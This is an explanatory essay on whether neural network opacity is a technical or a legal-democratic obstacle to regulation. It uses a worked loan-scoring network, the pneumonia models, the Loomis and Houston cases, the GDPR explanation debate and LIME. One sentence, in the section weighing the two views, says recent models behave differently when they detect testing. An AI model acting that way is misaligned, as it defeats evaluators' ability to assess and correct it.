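# Whether neural network opacity is a technical or a legal-democratic obstacle to regulating AI

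## What makes a neural network opaque, and why regulators care

A neural network is a computer program that uses a series of simple arithmetic steps to turn numbers (an applicant's income, the brightness of each dot in an X-ray) into other numbers (a credit score, the chance of a tumour). The multipliers in those steps are called weights. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights from past examples, and no programmer writes down the resulting rules. A patient reader can work out the rules of a small network, but nobody can fully work out those of a large one, not even the engineers who built it and can print out every weight.

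A system is opaque to people when they cannot trace its outputs to reasons they can understand. Lawmakers care because much of the law assumes that someone can explain why a decision was made. People who agree that neural networks are opaque still disagree about what kind of problem this is. On the engineering view, opacity is a defect or limit that better methods, testing and design can remove or make harmless. On the legal-democratic view, it undermines accountability and public control in ways that technical progress alone cannot repair.

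### A network with six weights

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on two facts, income *i* and debt *d*, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Its network consists of three lines:

- h1 = max(0, 2i − d)
- h2 = max(0, i + d − 1)
- score = h1 − 3·h2

The bank approves the loan if the score is above 0. The expression max(0, x), which engineers call a ReLU, equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Income and debt form the input layer, h1 and h2 form a hidden layer, and the score forms the output layer. Networks with more than one hidden layer are called "deep", and the networks that concern regulators usually have many hidden layers.

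The −3 came from training, not from a choice anyone at the bank made. Training starts with random weights and records of old loans, each marked as repaid or not. The procedure scores a few of those loans, measures how wrong the scores are, and uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error. It adjusts all the weights slightly in the directions that reduce the error, then takes the next few loans. For example, the records might include a borrower with income 0.6 and debt 0.8 who repaid in full. That borrower's h1 and h2 are both 0.4, so the score is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, which is too low. Changing the −3 to −2.9 would raise the score to −0.76. The next loan may push the weight back again. After many such adjustments the engineers stop, and the weights at that point are the rule.

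A new applicant has the same figures, income 0.6 and debt 0.8. The score is −0.8, so the bank refuses the application. When the applicant finds better-paid work and income rises to 0.7, the score falls to −0.9.

| Income | Debt | h1 | h2 | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.8 | refused |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.9 | refused |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | approved |
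| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | refused |

The last two rows are worse, since the bank lends to the lower earner of two people with the same debt. This happens because the three lines simplify to score = 3 − i − 4d whenever h1 and h2 are both above zero, so extra income lowers the score. An extra 0.1 of income adds 0.2 through h1 and subtracts 0.3 through h2.

Every number in this example was public from the start, but the oddity appears only when someone does the algebra. A reader who glanced at the weights would see income multiplied by 2 in the first line and might well conclude that earning more helps.

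Two hidden units, each either at zero or above it, give four cases to check, each with its own short formula. Twenty units give up to 1,048,576 cases. Current language and image models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). Reading a hundred billion weights at one per second would take about 3,200 years and would not reveal an oddity of this kind, because the oddity lies in how the weights combine. The inputs to such a model are also word fragments or single pixels, which makes it much harder even to say what an oddity would look like.

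### Where the opacity comes from

Much of the later literature starts from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, which distinguishes three forms of opacity. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates them. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is lack of technical skill, since reading code is a specialist's job. The third is complexity, a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and human-scale reasoning.

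The forms of opacity call for different remedies. If the bank keeps its three lines secret, publishing them solves the problem, though *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) warns that corporate and governmental interests make this form hard to eliminate. If the bank publishes them and the applicant doesn't know what a max function is, education or an independent adviser would help. For complexity, the same work recommends simpler models, perhaps with some loss of accuracy, while *The What, the Why, and the How* favors systems that come with explanations. Burrell expected no single tool to be enough. The article's conclusion, reproduced in DataEthics' *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), calls for some mixture of audits, regulation, more transparent alternatives and education, depending on the application.

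Secrecy and complexity overlap more than the list suggests. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that whoever makes the decisions also picks the model, and so controls its complexity. A bank that wanted to hide something could therefore choose a complicated model and claim that its decisions can't be explained. They add that a more explainable model often performs only slightly worse, and that a lender can usefully disclose its training data and the system's objectives even when nobody can follow the computation. They advise against taking claims of technical opacity at face value.

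"Complexity" is also a loose word. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard tries to specify what it covers. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, the training data produced the weights. Doctors give both types of reason. They may say that a patch on the scan looks like a tumour, or that a patient's symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer.

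Writers have blamed five properties of deep networks for their opacity. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that everybody accepts as transparent, such as a small decision tree (a few nested if-then questions), and checking whether the model becomes opaque.

Continuity, meaning the use of smooth quantities in place of yes-or-no values, does not make a network opaque; a rule about people over a certain height and age is easy to follow. Nonlinearity does not make it opaque either. A ReLU is a threshold, and simple tax systems work the same way. Søgaard chains two ReLUs together, and the result can still be worked out by hand as three simple cases. Writers also complain that hidden values such as h1 have no independent meaning, a property Søgaard calls instrumentality. The reply is that scientists routinely combine variables, as when they use mass as shorthand for volume times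 density.

Size makes a model's decisions opaque. Søgaard's example is a program that sorts film reviews by counting favourable and unfavourable words. "These eight words outweigh these four" explains a decision, but a list of thousands of words on each side doesn't, because nobody can hold them all in mind. This is true even though the program only adds up separate pieces of evidence. Size alone doesn't make training opaque, however, because anyone can still compute any single parameter of the program from the data. Training-opacity comes from the fifth property, incrementality, which means training on small batches in an order that affects the result. Even a network with two weights is opaque in this way.

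By these definitions, the loan network is transparent at inference and opaque in its training. A person can work out by hand why the score for income 0.6 and debt 0.8 is −0.8, but can't tell from the −3 which past loans produced it.

Søgaard concedes having no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity; the claim rests on finding no small model in the literature that has it. It also depends partly on the definitions, which concern what an expert could say, and most borrowers are not experts. If size is the cause, any readable account of a large network is a summary that leaves things out. Engineers can sometimes delete 95% of a network's weights with little loss of performance, but a network of a million weights would still have 50,000. Søgaard describes the search for a readable substitute as minimising the total disagreement between the substitute's outputs and the original's,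 plus λ times the number of parameters in the substitute. λ determines how heavily length is penalised, but the formula does not set its value, and an engineer and a refused applicant might well want different values.

Others think size is not the only source of opacity. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice, partly because no human can tell which parts of the finished program came from its programmers and which from the data. This is close to what Søgaard calls training-opacity. On Søgaard's account, a full record of the training run would supply the missing history, though condensing that record into something a person could use is much harder than summarising the finished network.

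In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) instead classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge. Opacity is "shallow" when a bank could find out the reason for a decision but does not tell the applicant, and "standard" when the experts do not know either. It is "deep" when nobody could know even with ideal methods, and Müller's examples of this concern data more than networks. If an applicant asks whether the bank's records could reveal anything about their health, the bank can say what today's methods extract. It cannot say what a future method might extract, or what the records would show if someone combined them with another dataset, and publishing every weight in a network would not provide that information. Müller infers that people often cannot give informed consent to such uses of their data, since there is no way to inform them.

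### Opacity and unpredictability

Opacity often makes a system unpredictable, meaning that nobody can say in advance how it will behave on untested inputs. Wood and Rebera imagine a security service whose opaque image-recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat. The users cannot foresee the mistake because they cannot see what the system relies on. Opacity and unpredictability are easy to confuse, but a system can have one without the other.

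Suppose the bank replaces its three lines with a network of a billion weights, while application forms still record only income and debt, each rounded to the nearest hundredth. That makes 101 possible values for each, and 10,201 possible applicants. An engineer runs the network on all of them and saves the results. The bank now knows every answer before anyone applies, but understands the reasons for those answers no better than before, so the system is perfectly predictable and still opaque. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) describes a related but weaker case, in which an observer may be able to forecast, with some statistical confidence, the outcome that a more capable system will reach, but not the steps it will take.

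Conversely, a program can be transparent but hard to predict. One example starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. It repeats this until it reaches 1 and counts the steps. A child can follow every line and check every answer, but reading the rule gives almost no idea how many steps the next number will take. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, from 27 takes 111, and from 28 takes 18.

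Large networks tend to be both opaque and unpredictable. Their size makes them opaque, and they have far too many possible inputs for anyone to tabulate. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) attributes unpredictability even to "frozen" systems, which do not change after release, because an almost imperceptible change in the input can abruptly change the output. The distinction between opacity and unpredictability matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other, as the engineer's table of 10,201 answers shows. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists them as separate problems. It prescribes extensive testing across scenarios and edge cases for unpredictability, and interpretable models or explanations for the lack of explainability.

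### Why regulators care

The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence also distinguished opacity from complexity and unpredictability, and named all three among the features of AI that make existing law hard to enforce. The Commission recognised that rules on discrimination, data protection and product safety already applied to AI, and was mostly concerned about proof. If an authority cannot verify how a decision was made, it cannot verify whether the decision broke the rules. Someone injured by a self-driving car may have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, and may have no access to the evidence for any of these.

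If the loan network's quirk about income mainly affected one ethnic group, a regulator without the weights would see a pattern of refusals but not its cause. With the billion-weight version, even a regulator who had all the weights might not be much closer to finding the cause.

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, sets transparency duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring. *Recital 72*, in the Act's preamble, cites concerns about "opacity and complexity" and calls for instructions that let deployers, the parties using a system, understand how it works and where its limits lie. In credit scoring the deployer is the bank, so borrowers have to look elsewhere in the law for transparency. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

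### The two views at full strength

The engineering view can start from Søgaard's remark that everything a network computes is explicit and "could, in theory, be printed out". The same cannot be done for a person. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep-apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows, and who now diagnoses apnoea in a new patient with bushy eyebrows. Mary may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her, and there is good evidence that people's reports about their own motives are unreliable. Engineers can rerun a network on the same patient with only the eyebrows changed, as many times as they like, but a medical board could not run this test on Mary.

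Engineers can also fix the problems they find. Once they notice that income counts against the applicant, they can change the −3 to −1 so that it counts in the applicant's favour. At debt 0.8, the applicant with income 0.6 now scores 0, and the raise to 0.7 lifts the score to 0.1 and secures the loan. The same algebra shows that extra income still lowers the score for some people whose income is less than half their debt, but an engineer can fix that too. Where engineers don't understand a network, testing can limit the harm it does, and where a decision requires reasons, the bank can use a model simple enough to provide them. On this view, regulators face a hard research problem and a set of design choices, and it would be strange to hold networks to a standard of openness that no loan officer has met.

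Someone who holds the legal-democratic view can accept nearly all of this. Suppose the engineers correctly tell the applicant that the score was 3 − i − 4d. The applicant now knows how the refusal came about. But Müller argues that someone who asks "why?" after a refusal also wants a justification, meaning reasons that make the decision acceptable. The fact that h2 has a weight of −3 does not justify turning anyone down. Somebody with authority has to take responsibility for the rule and defend it, and the applicant needs a way to contest it. Mary's reasoning may be hidden, but she can be held accountable because she holds a licence and a board can summon her.

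*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes its standard from political theory. A legitimate arrangement rests on reasons that are accessible to the people it binds, and those people can in practice challenge, review and override decisions about them. Understanding held only by the vendor's engineers does not meet this standard. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) counts an "opacity deficit" among AI's shortcomings as a source of legitimate authority. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) goes further and treats opacity as a condition of what the technology is for, namely insights beyond human capacity. If a network is valuable because it finds patterns that people cannot follow, requiring it to be followable means giving up that value, and more research funding would not resolve the conflict.

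Wood and Rebera, whose main case is military, don't fit into one camp. They think people with good judgment, sound character and a minimum of knowledge about a system can use it responsibly even if they never fully understand it.

Evidence on two questions can inform the dispute. The first is whether the obstacle would disappear if engineers understood the systems perfectly. If it would, better explanations should enable people to overturn decisions and courts to assign fault. The second is whether full disclosure to the public would remove the obstacle. Rost expects the second answer to vary with the system. COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts consult in sentencing, is opaque because its workings are a trade secret, which forced disclosure could remedy. The most advanced models remain opaque even with access to every weight and training log, partly because recent models behave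 differently when they detect that someone is testing them.

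## From credit-denial notices to the dispute over a right to explanation, 1974 to 2018

Lenders were already scoring loan applicants by formula when lawmakers began requiring them to explain the results. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress extended in 1976, bans discrimination in lending and entitles refused applicants to a statement of "specific reasons". In 1995, the European Union introduced a right to know the logic of automated decisions. The later argument over explaining neural networks' decisions grew out of these two rules, although their drafters had much simpler systems in mind.

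### Reasons for refusing a loan

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes how the American duty works. Regulation B, the Federal Reserve's rule for applying the Act, requires lenders to name the principal reasons for a refusal. Telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough. The rule's sample form lists 24 possible reasons, such as "length of residence" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". Most lenders choose from this list because proper use of the form protects them legally. Official guidance says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

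A 1976 Senate report described two expected benefits of these notices. Applicants would learn where their credit was weak, and lenders who knew they had to explain their decisions would be less inclined to discriminate.

By 1980 the legal scholar Winnie Taylor had found problems with credit-denial notices. Taylor imagined a lender that adds up points for eight facts about each applicant, such as occupation and home ownership. Someone who falls one point short could have got the loan by doing slightly better on any of the eight. All eight are therefore principal reasons, and a lender that lists only four in its notice has picked them arbitrarily.

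Taylor also described a scorecard that a real lender used. Applicants got 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points between six months and 1 year 5 months, and 27 points between a year and a half and 3 years 5 months. They could not get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. If this lender refused someone who had spent a year at the same address and gave "length of residence" as a reason, an applicant who stayed put and reapplied six months later, as that reason would suggest, would have three points fewer.

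A denial notice based on the six-weight loan network would have the same fault. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" fairly describes the applicant with income 0.7 and debt 0.8, yet a pay rise would lower that applicant's score. Such notices mislead because they name a factor and leave out the rule. This was true even of Taylor's scorecard, which was far simpler than any modern network and which a clerk could have added up by hand.

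Selbst and Barocas think lenders have since moved away from such scorecards, probably because of the duty to give reasons. Many lenders now constrain their models so that a change in any one factor always moves the score in the same direction. They can then compare an applicant with an ideal customer, rank the factors by the size of the gap, and print the top four. The constraint may make the models somewhat less accurate. Engineers solved this problem because the law required them to, a point that neither side of the dispute over opacity tends to emphasise. In 2022 the American consumer-finance regulator addressed what the same duty requires of lenders with more complex models.

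The notices are less effective against discrimination. A lender who refused people because of their race would have to lie on the form, but one who used a known proxy for race could truthfully name it as the reason. Many unfair scoring systems involve no intent to discriminate, and the unfairness appears only in the pattern of refusals across groups, which applicants cannot see from their own refusals.

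The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive instead gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing (Article 15), and let them ask for knowledge of the "logic involved" (Article 12). Selbst and Barocas call the American notices "outcome-based", since they list the facts that mattered in one case, and the European duty "logic-based", since it concerns the rules. For the loan network, an American notice would mention income and debt, while a European answer could give the formula that applies to the refused applicant and so reveal the quirk about income. This advantage went largely unused, and courts said little about the Directive's rules on automated decisions in its 23 years.

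### The pneumonia models

Such rules protect the person who receives a decision. A medical project in the mid-1990s showed that the people who build a model may need to understand it even more. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyzes its data with newer methods.

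The neural networks predicted best. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset the neural network reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much older method that adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a probability. On a second dataset the network's lead was only about 0.02. Despite the networks' higher accuracy, the team judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

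The reason came from a third method, which was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read. One of its rules said that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma didn't make pneumonia less dangerous. The pattern appeared in the records because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they survived more often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed intensive care to survive.

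Ordinary testing would not have caught this. Engineers usually test a model on patients left out of the training data, but the asthmatics among them had gone to intensive care too. A model that rated them as low-risk would have scored well because it had learned the dangerous pattern. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, generalises the point with an imaginary model that has data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95 on test data. Caruana says a hospital could not safely use it unless a human expert could first understand and edit it.

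The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma rule, without finding it there, because the network had trained on the same kind of records and was better at finding patterns. They knew several ways to remove the rule, such as retraining without asthmatics. They worried more about similar patterns that did not appear in the readable rules. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, and the network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective.

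The error came from the data, and the network's opacity hid it. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight in that model and change it to a positive one.

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues tried to get the accuracy without the opacity. Their model gives each fact about the patient its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

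The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death. Most terms depend on one fact, and ten depend on a pair of facts. A doctor can look at each curve separately. The baseline risk is about 10%, or −2.2 in log-odds. Being under 50 subtracts roughly 0.25, and being over 85 adds roughly 0.35. For patients who are average in every other respect, the risk is therefore about 8% for those under 50 and 14% for those over 85.

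On 14,199 patients from the second dataset, of whom 1,542 had died, this model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that it performed as well as the best neural networks from the original project. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, two patterns the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care was again the cause, and proposed to investigate before removing either pattern.

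This is about the best evidence for the engineering view before 2018. Better design removed the opacity, apparently without reducing accuracy, and exposed dangers that had been in the data for twenty years. But the pneumonia records contained only 46 facts per patient, each with a name that doctors recognised. The same article applies the method to hospital readmissions, with 3,956 facts per patient and more than 4,000 terms in the model. The researchers showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients, rather than the whole model, and conceded that six terms could not give a complete explanation. The model's size made it partly opaque again even though every part remained readable, as we would expect from Søgaard's account.

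### Two court cases about secret formulas

In the best-known American case, a judge cited a risk score whose formula nobody outside the company that produced it could inspect. Police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in February 2013 after a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered a report from COMPAS, which rates a defendant's likelihood of reoffending from one to ten based on an interview and the criminal file. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the formula had produced his scores (Chesterman 2020, *Through A Glass, Darkly*). The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, telling him that the assessment had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community".

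Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check whether the scores were accurate. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that the scores were based on public records and Loomis's own answers, so he could check that information and argue that the result was wrong. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

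The court did bar judges from letting a score decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing scores to carry written warnings, including that the developer keeps its weights secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that the developer designed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

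Teachers in Houston did better when their union sued over EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS that their school district used to rate them. The district relied on the ratings when it decided whose contracts to end. EVAAS uses earlier test results to estimate how well a teacher's pupils should do, compares the estimate with their actual results, and attributes the difference to the teacher. SAS kept the equations and source code secret, and the district did not check the ratings itself.

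In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected some of the union's claims but allowed the due process claim to go to trial, because teachers with a protected interest in their jobs had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The judge reasoned that when a public body makes high-stakes decisions with a secret formula that people cannot check, the remedy is to strike down the policy rather than force the formula's owner, in this case SAS, to disclose it. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

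COMPAS and EVAAS were secret statistical tools, not neural networks. The developer's published guide to COMPAS gives its violence score as a weighted sum of a few items, including age and age at first arrest, but omits the weights. EVAAS belongs to a family of linear statistical models that researchers had used for decades. An expert with the formulas and the data could have recalculated either system's results. Chesterman calls such secrecy "proprietary" opacity. Loomis, which people often cite as a warning about black-box AI, concerned what a company may withhold, and a judge could have quickly resolved most of the problem by ordering disclosure.

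Disclosure would not have solved another problem in the Houston case. EVAAS calculates teachers' scores together, and the district told teachers that it could not correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might change other teachers' ratings. A teacher who proved a mistake might therefore still fail to get it fixed. This obstacle exists because the district bought a system with no procedure for corrections, not because the software is hard to understand, and it fits the legal-democratic view better than anything in Loomis.

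### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

In 2016 the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, which replaced the 1995 Directive on 25 May 2018. Several of its provisions bear on automated decisions:

- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for example where the person consents or a contract requires it. In those two cases the company must provide safeguards, including "at least" human intervention and the chance to express a view and contest the decision.
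- Articles 13 and 14 require companies to tell people about such processing, and Article 15 lets people ask. All three cover "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the "envisaged consequences".
- Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions a right to obtain an explanation of a decision. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind anyone by themselves.

The computer scientists Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the dispute in 2016, before the GDPR took effect, by announcing that it would create a "right to explanation". As Babic and Cohen (2024) note, Goodman and Flaxman based this claim on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". If they were right, a company using a neural network that nobody could explain might be breaking the law.

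Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a particular decision. Companies must give the information in Articles 13 and 14 when they collect the data, before any decision exists, so it can only be general. People can use Article 15 after a decision, but its wording is the same, and "envisaged consequences" refers to future effects. The safeguards listed in Article 22 do not include an explanation. Only the recital mentions one, and legislators had considered putting it in the binding text but left it out. On this reading, people have a right to be informed about the system, which a company can satisfy with a fairly general description.

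Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered the same year. They thought the argument over the phrase "right to explanation" had become a distraction, because the law requires information that is *meaningful* to the person affected. That person must at least learn enough to exercise their other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also denied that explanations of a system can be separated so neatly from explanations of its particular decisions, because people who know a system's logic and their own data can work out why it decided as it did.

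In the loan network, an applicant who learns that the score is 3 − i − 4d, and who knows that i is 0.7 and d is 0.8, has a complete explanation of the resulting −0.9. A network with a billion weights has no such formula, and a general description ("the system considers your income and your debts") gives almost no information about any one refusal. So although the two camps were arguing about legal texts, the answer depends partly on the model. Selbst and Powles are right about systems with a short and readable logic, but the gap that Wachter and colleagues described remains for large neural networks.

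Other lawyers relied on the right to contest. In *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, Mostowy (2020) argues that Article 22 implies an explanation of the individual decision, since people can hardly contest a decision without knowing its grounds. This seems the strongest argument for a right to explanation, because it does not depend on treating the recital as binding, and because the words "at least" make the listed safeguards a minimum. Mostowy also reports a 2021 Amsterdam judgment that read Articles 15 and 22 together and ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain the logic of an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice settled the main point only in 2025, in favour of people who want to know how a system used their data.

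In a 2017 article, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation is "probably not the remedy you are looking for". They doubted that machine learning could supply explanations that would satisfy the people who wanted them, and they worried about placing the burden on individuals, most of whom lack the time and expertise to pursue a company. They preferred other tools in the GDPR, such as impact assessments, which companies must carry out before risky processing. Researchers later tested whether explanations help people overturn decisions.

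### Kroll on the fallacy of inscrutability

Edwards and Veale shifted attention from the single decision to the system. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, went further and denied that inscrutable systems exist. Kroll argued that people build every system for a purpose and at some point decide that it is good enough to use. They have reasons for that decision, regardless of how the network works internally. If they have no good reasons, Kroll calls using the system "malpractice".

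Kroll wants to know who chose a system's requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how anyone knows that the finished system meets those requirements. In one of Kroll's examples, a lending model has learned to predict repayment from how well borrowers dress. The correlation may be strong, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants can dress up. A competent reviewer would reject the model without studying its internal workings.

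Outsiders can also learn a lot by comparing inputs with results. ProPublica journalists did this with COMPAS, without having its formula, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. An explanation of one person's score would not have revealed the disparity, which is why Kroll opposes an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity.

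Kroll's argument fits some of the evidence well. The Wisconsin court's warning that the developer had not designed COMPAS for sentencing is the sort of fact Kroll wants on record, and it matters more than the value of any weight. Caruana makes a similar observation about the pneumonia model, which, unrepaired, is good for a health insurer but dangerous for a hospital deciding on admissions. An insurer can use the fact that asthmatics usually survive under normal care, but a hospital would be using the prediction to withdraw that care. The model is the same in both cases, so nobody could discover this difference by examining it alone.

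But the pneumonia case also counts against Kroll. The researchers had a clear purpose, and they compared several methods on separate test data. A good reviewer might have found the asthma problem on paper by asking what treatment the patients in the records had received, but the researchers found it because one of their models was readable. The chest-pain pattern went unnoticed until a better readable model revealed it two decades later. People can only document the risks they have thought of, and looking inside a model is one way to find the others. Kroll could reply that the researchers' refusal to use the network was itself responsible engineering. It was, but they refused because they could not see what was in the network, and that would be an odd reason if inscrutability were a fallacy.

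Kroll acknowledges a more practical difficulty, which is that design records almost always exist but the people who need them for a review usually cannot get them. Kroll attributes this to power rather than technology. If so, the engineering practices Kroll recommends protect outsiders only when a legislature or a court forces companies to open their files. Although Kroll starts from the claim that engineers can understand their systems, these recommendations therefore require much of what the legal-democratic view demands.

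### Inscrutable and nonintuitive rules

Selbst and Barocas accept that some models are beyond human understanding, but think critics have confused two complaints. They call a model *inscrutable* when its rules are so numerous and entangled that nobody could run it in their head and predict what it will do. They call a model *nonintuitive* when people can see the rule but cannot think of a sensible reason for it.

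One of their examples of a nonintuitive rule comes from a study of employees, which found that those who installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. The rule is one line long and anyone can apply it, but that doesn't settle whether an employer should hire on that basis. Installing a browser may be a sign of initiative, or the pattern may be a coincidence. Simplifying or publishing the model would not help, because the rule is already simple and fully disclosed.

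The distinction explains why the asthma case is so persuasive, and perhaps too persuasive. Doctors saw that the rule was absurd and knew enough about hospitals to explain where it came from. Selbst and Barocas imagine that the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead. Doctors would then have had no explanation for the rule and no good grounds for keeping or deleting it. People also accept explanations too readily. A well-known image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow until they looked it up, and they concluded that the explanation would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

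The older examples also support the distinction. Taylor's scorecard was readable, but it is still hard to say why someone who moved in last month should be a safer borrower than someone who has stayed for two years. Once someone has done the algebra, the loan network is also readable but hard to explain. Strange rules are therefore not unique to neural networks, although Selbst and Barocas expect more of them from machine learning, which people value for finding patterns they would have missed.

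Selbst and Barocas slightly overstate the case when they treat intuition as the only way to get from reading a rule to judging it. Caruana and colleagues took the oddity of the chest-pain term as a reason to find out how hospitals had treated those patients, not as sufficient reason to delete it. Their intuition led them to a question that facts from outside the model could answer. This is fairly close to Selbst and Barocas's own remedy, which is to look beyond the model to the process that produced it and to make developers document their choices.

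Investigation can establish that a strange pattern is real, but whether a lender or an employer may act on it is still a legal question. The legal scholars whom Selbst and Barocas discuss would forbid a rule that disadvantages a protected group unless someone can sensibly explain why it works. The computer scientists in their examples remove obviously wrong rules but keep the merely strange ones. The first approach gives up some accurate predictions, while the second denies some people loans and jobs for reasons that nobody can defend to them. A better explanation of the model would not settle which of these is worse.

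## Explanation methods are built and tested, 2016 to 2022

While lawyers debated what the GDPR required, computer scientists built tools to explain models that nobody could interpret directly. Most of these tools give post-hoc explanations, in which a separate program analyzes a decision the finished model has made and describes the reasons for it. With such a tool, a bank could keep its billion-weight network and still give a rejected applicant reasons. If those reasons were reliable, better engineering would satisfy much of what the law requires.

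DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded part of this research through its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, which it planned in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The trade magazine Electronic Design put the programme's funding at $75 million. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes work on more explainable models, ways of presenting explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation effective. Gunning's 2017 slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list questions that users should be able to answer, such as when the system fails and how to correct an error.

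Part of the motive was legal and ethical. Electronic Design retells a story about an intelligence analyst who told Gunning she would have to justify any decision an AI recommended. DARPA treated this as a problem that research could solve. In 2021 Gunning and colleagues set out to review what had succeeded and failed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), a short project summary, still describes machines' inability to explain themselves as a limitation, though its wording is close to that of the 2017 slides. Researchers' tests of the most popular methods are more informative.

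### LIME fits a simple model around one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum. It chooses the formula g that minimises

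Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z, and g(z) is the simple formula's output. The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original case, and Ω(g) penalizes long formulas.

The six-weight network refused the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.8, giving a score of −0.8. If the altered copies stay very close to these figures, LIME recovers the formula that applies there, 3 − i − 4d. The weights are −1 for income and −4 for debt, so a pay rise lowers the score. If LIME spreads the copies evenly over all possible applicants and counts them equally, the best-fitting weights are +0.125 for income and −2.25 for debt, so a pay rise appears to raise it. Both fits are arithmetically correct. They differ because someone chose how far from the applicant the copies should extend. With thousands of inputs, nobody can draw a picture to check which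 distance is sensible.

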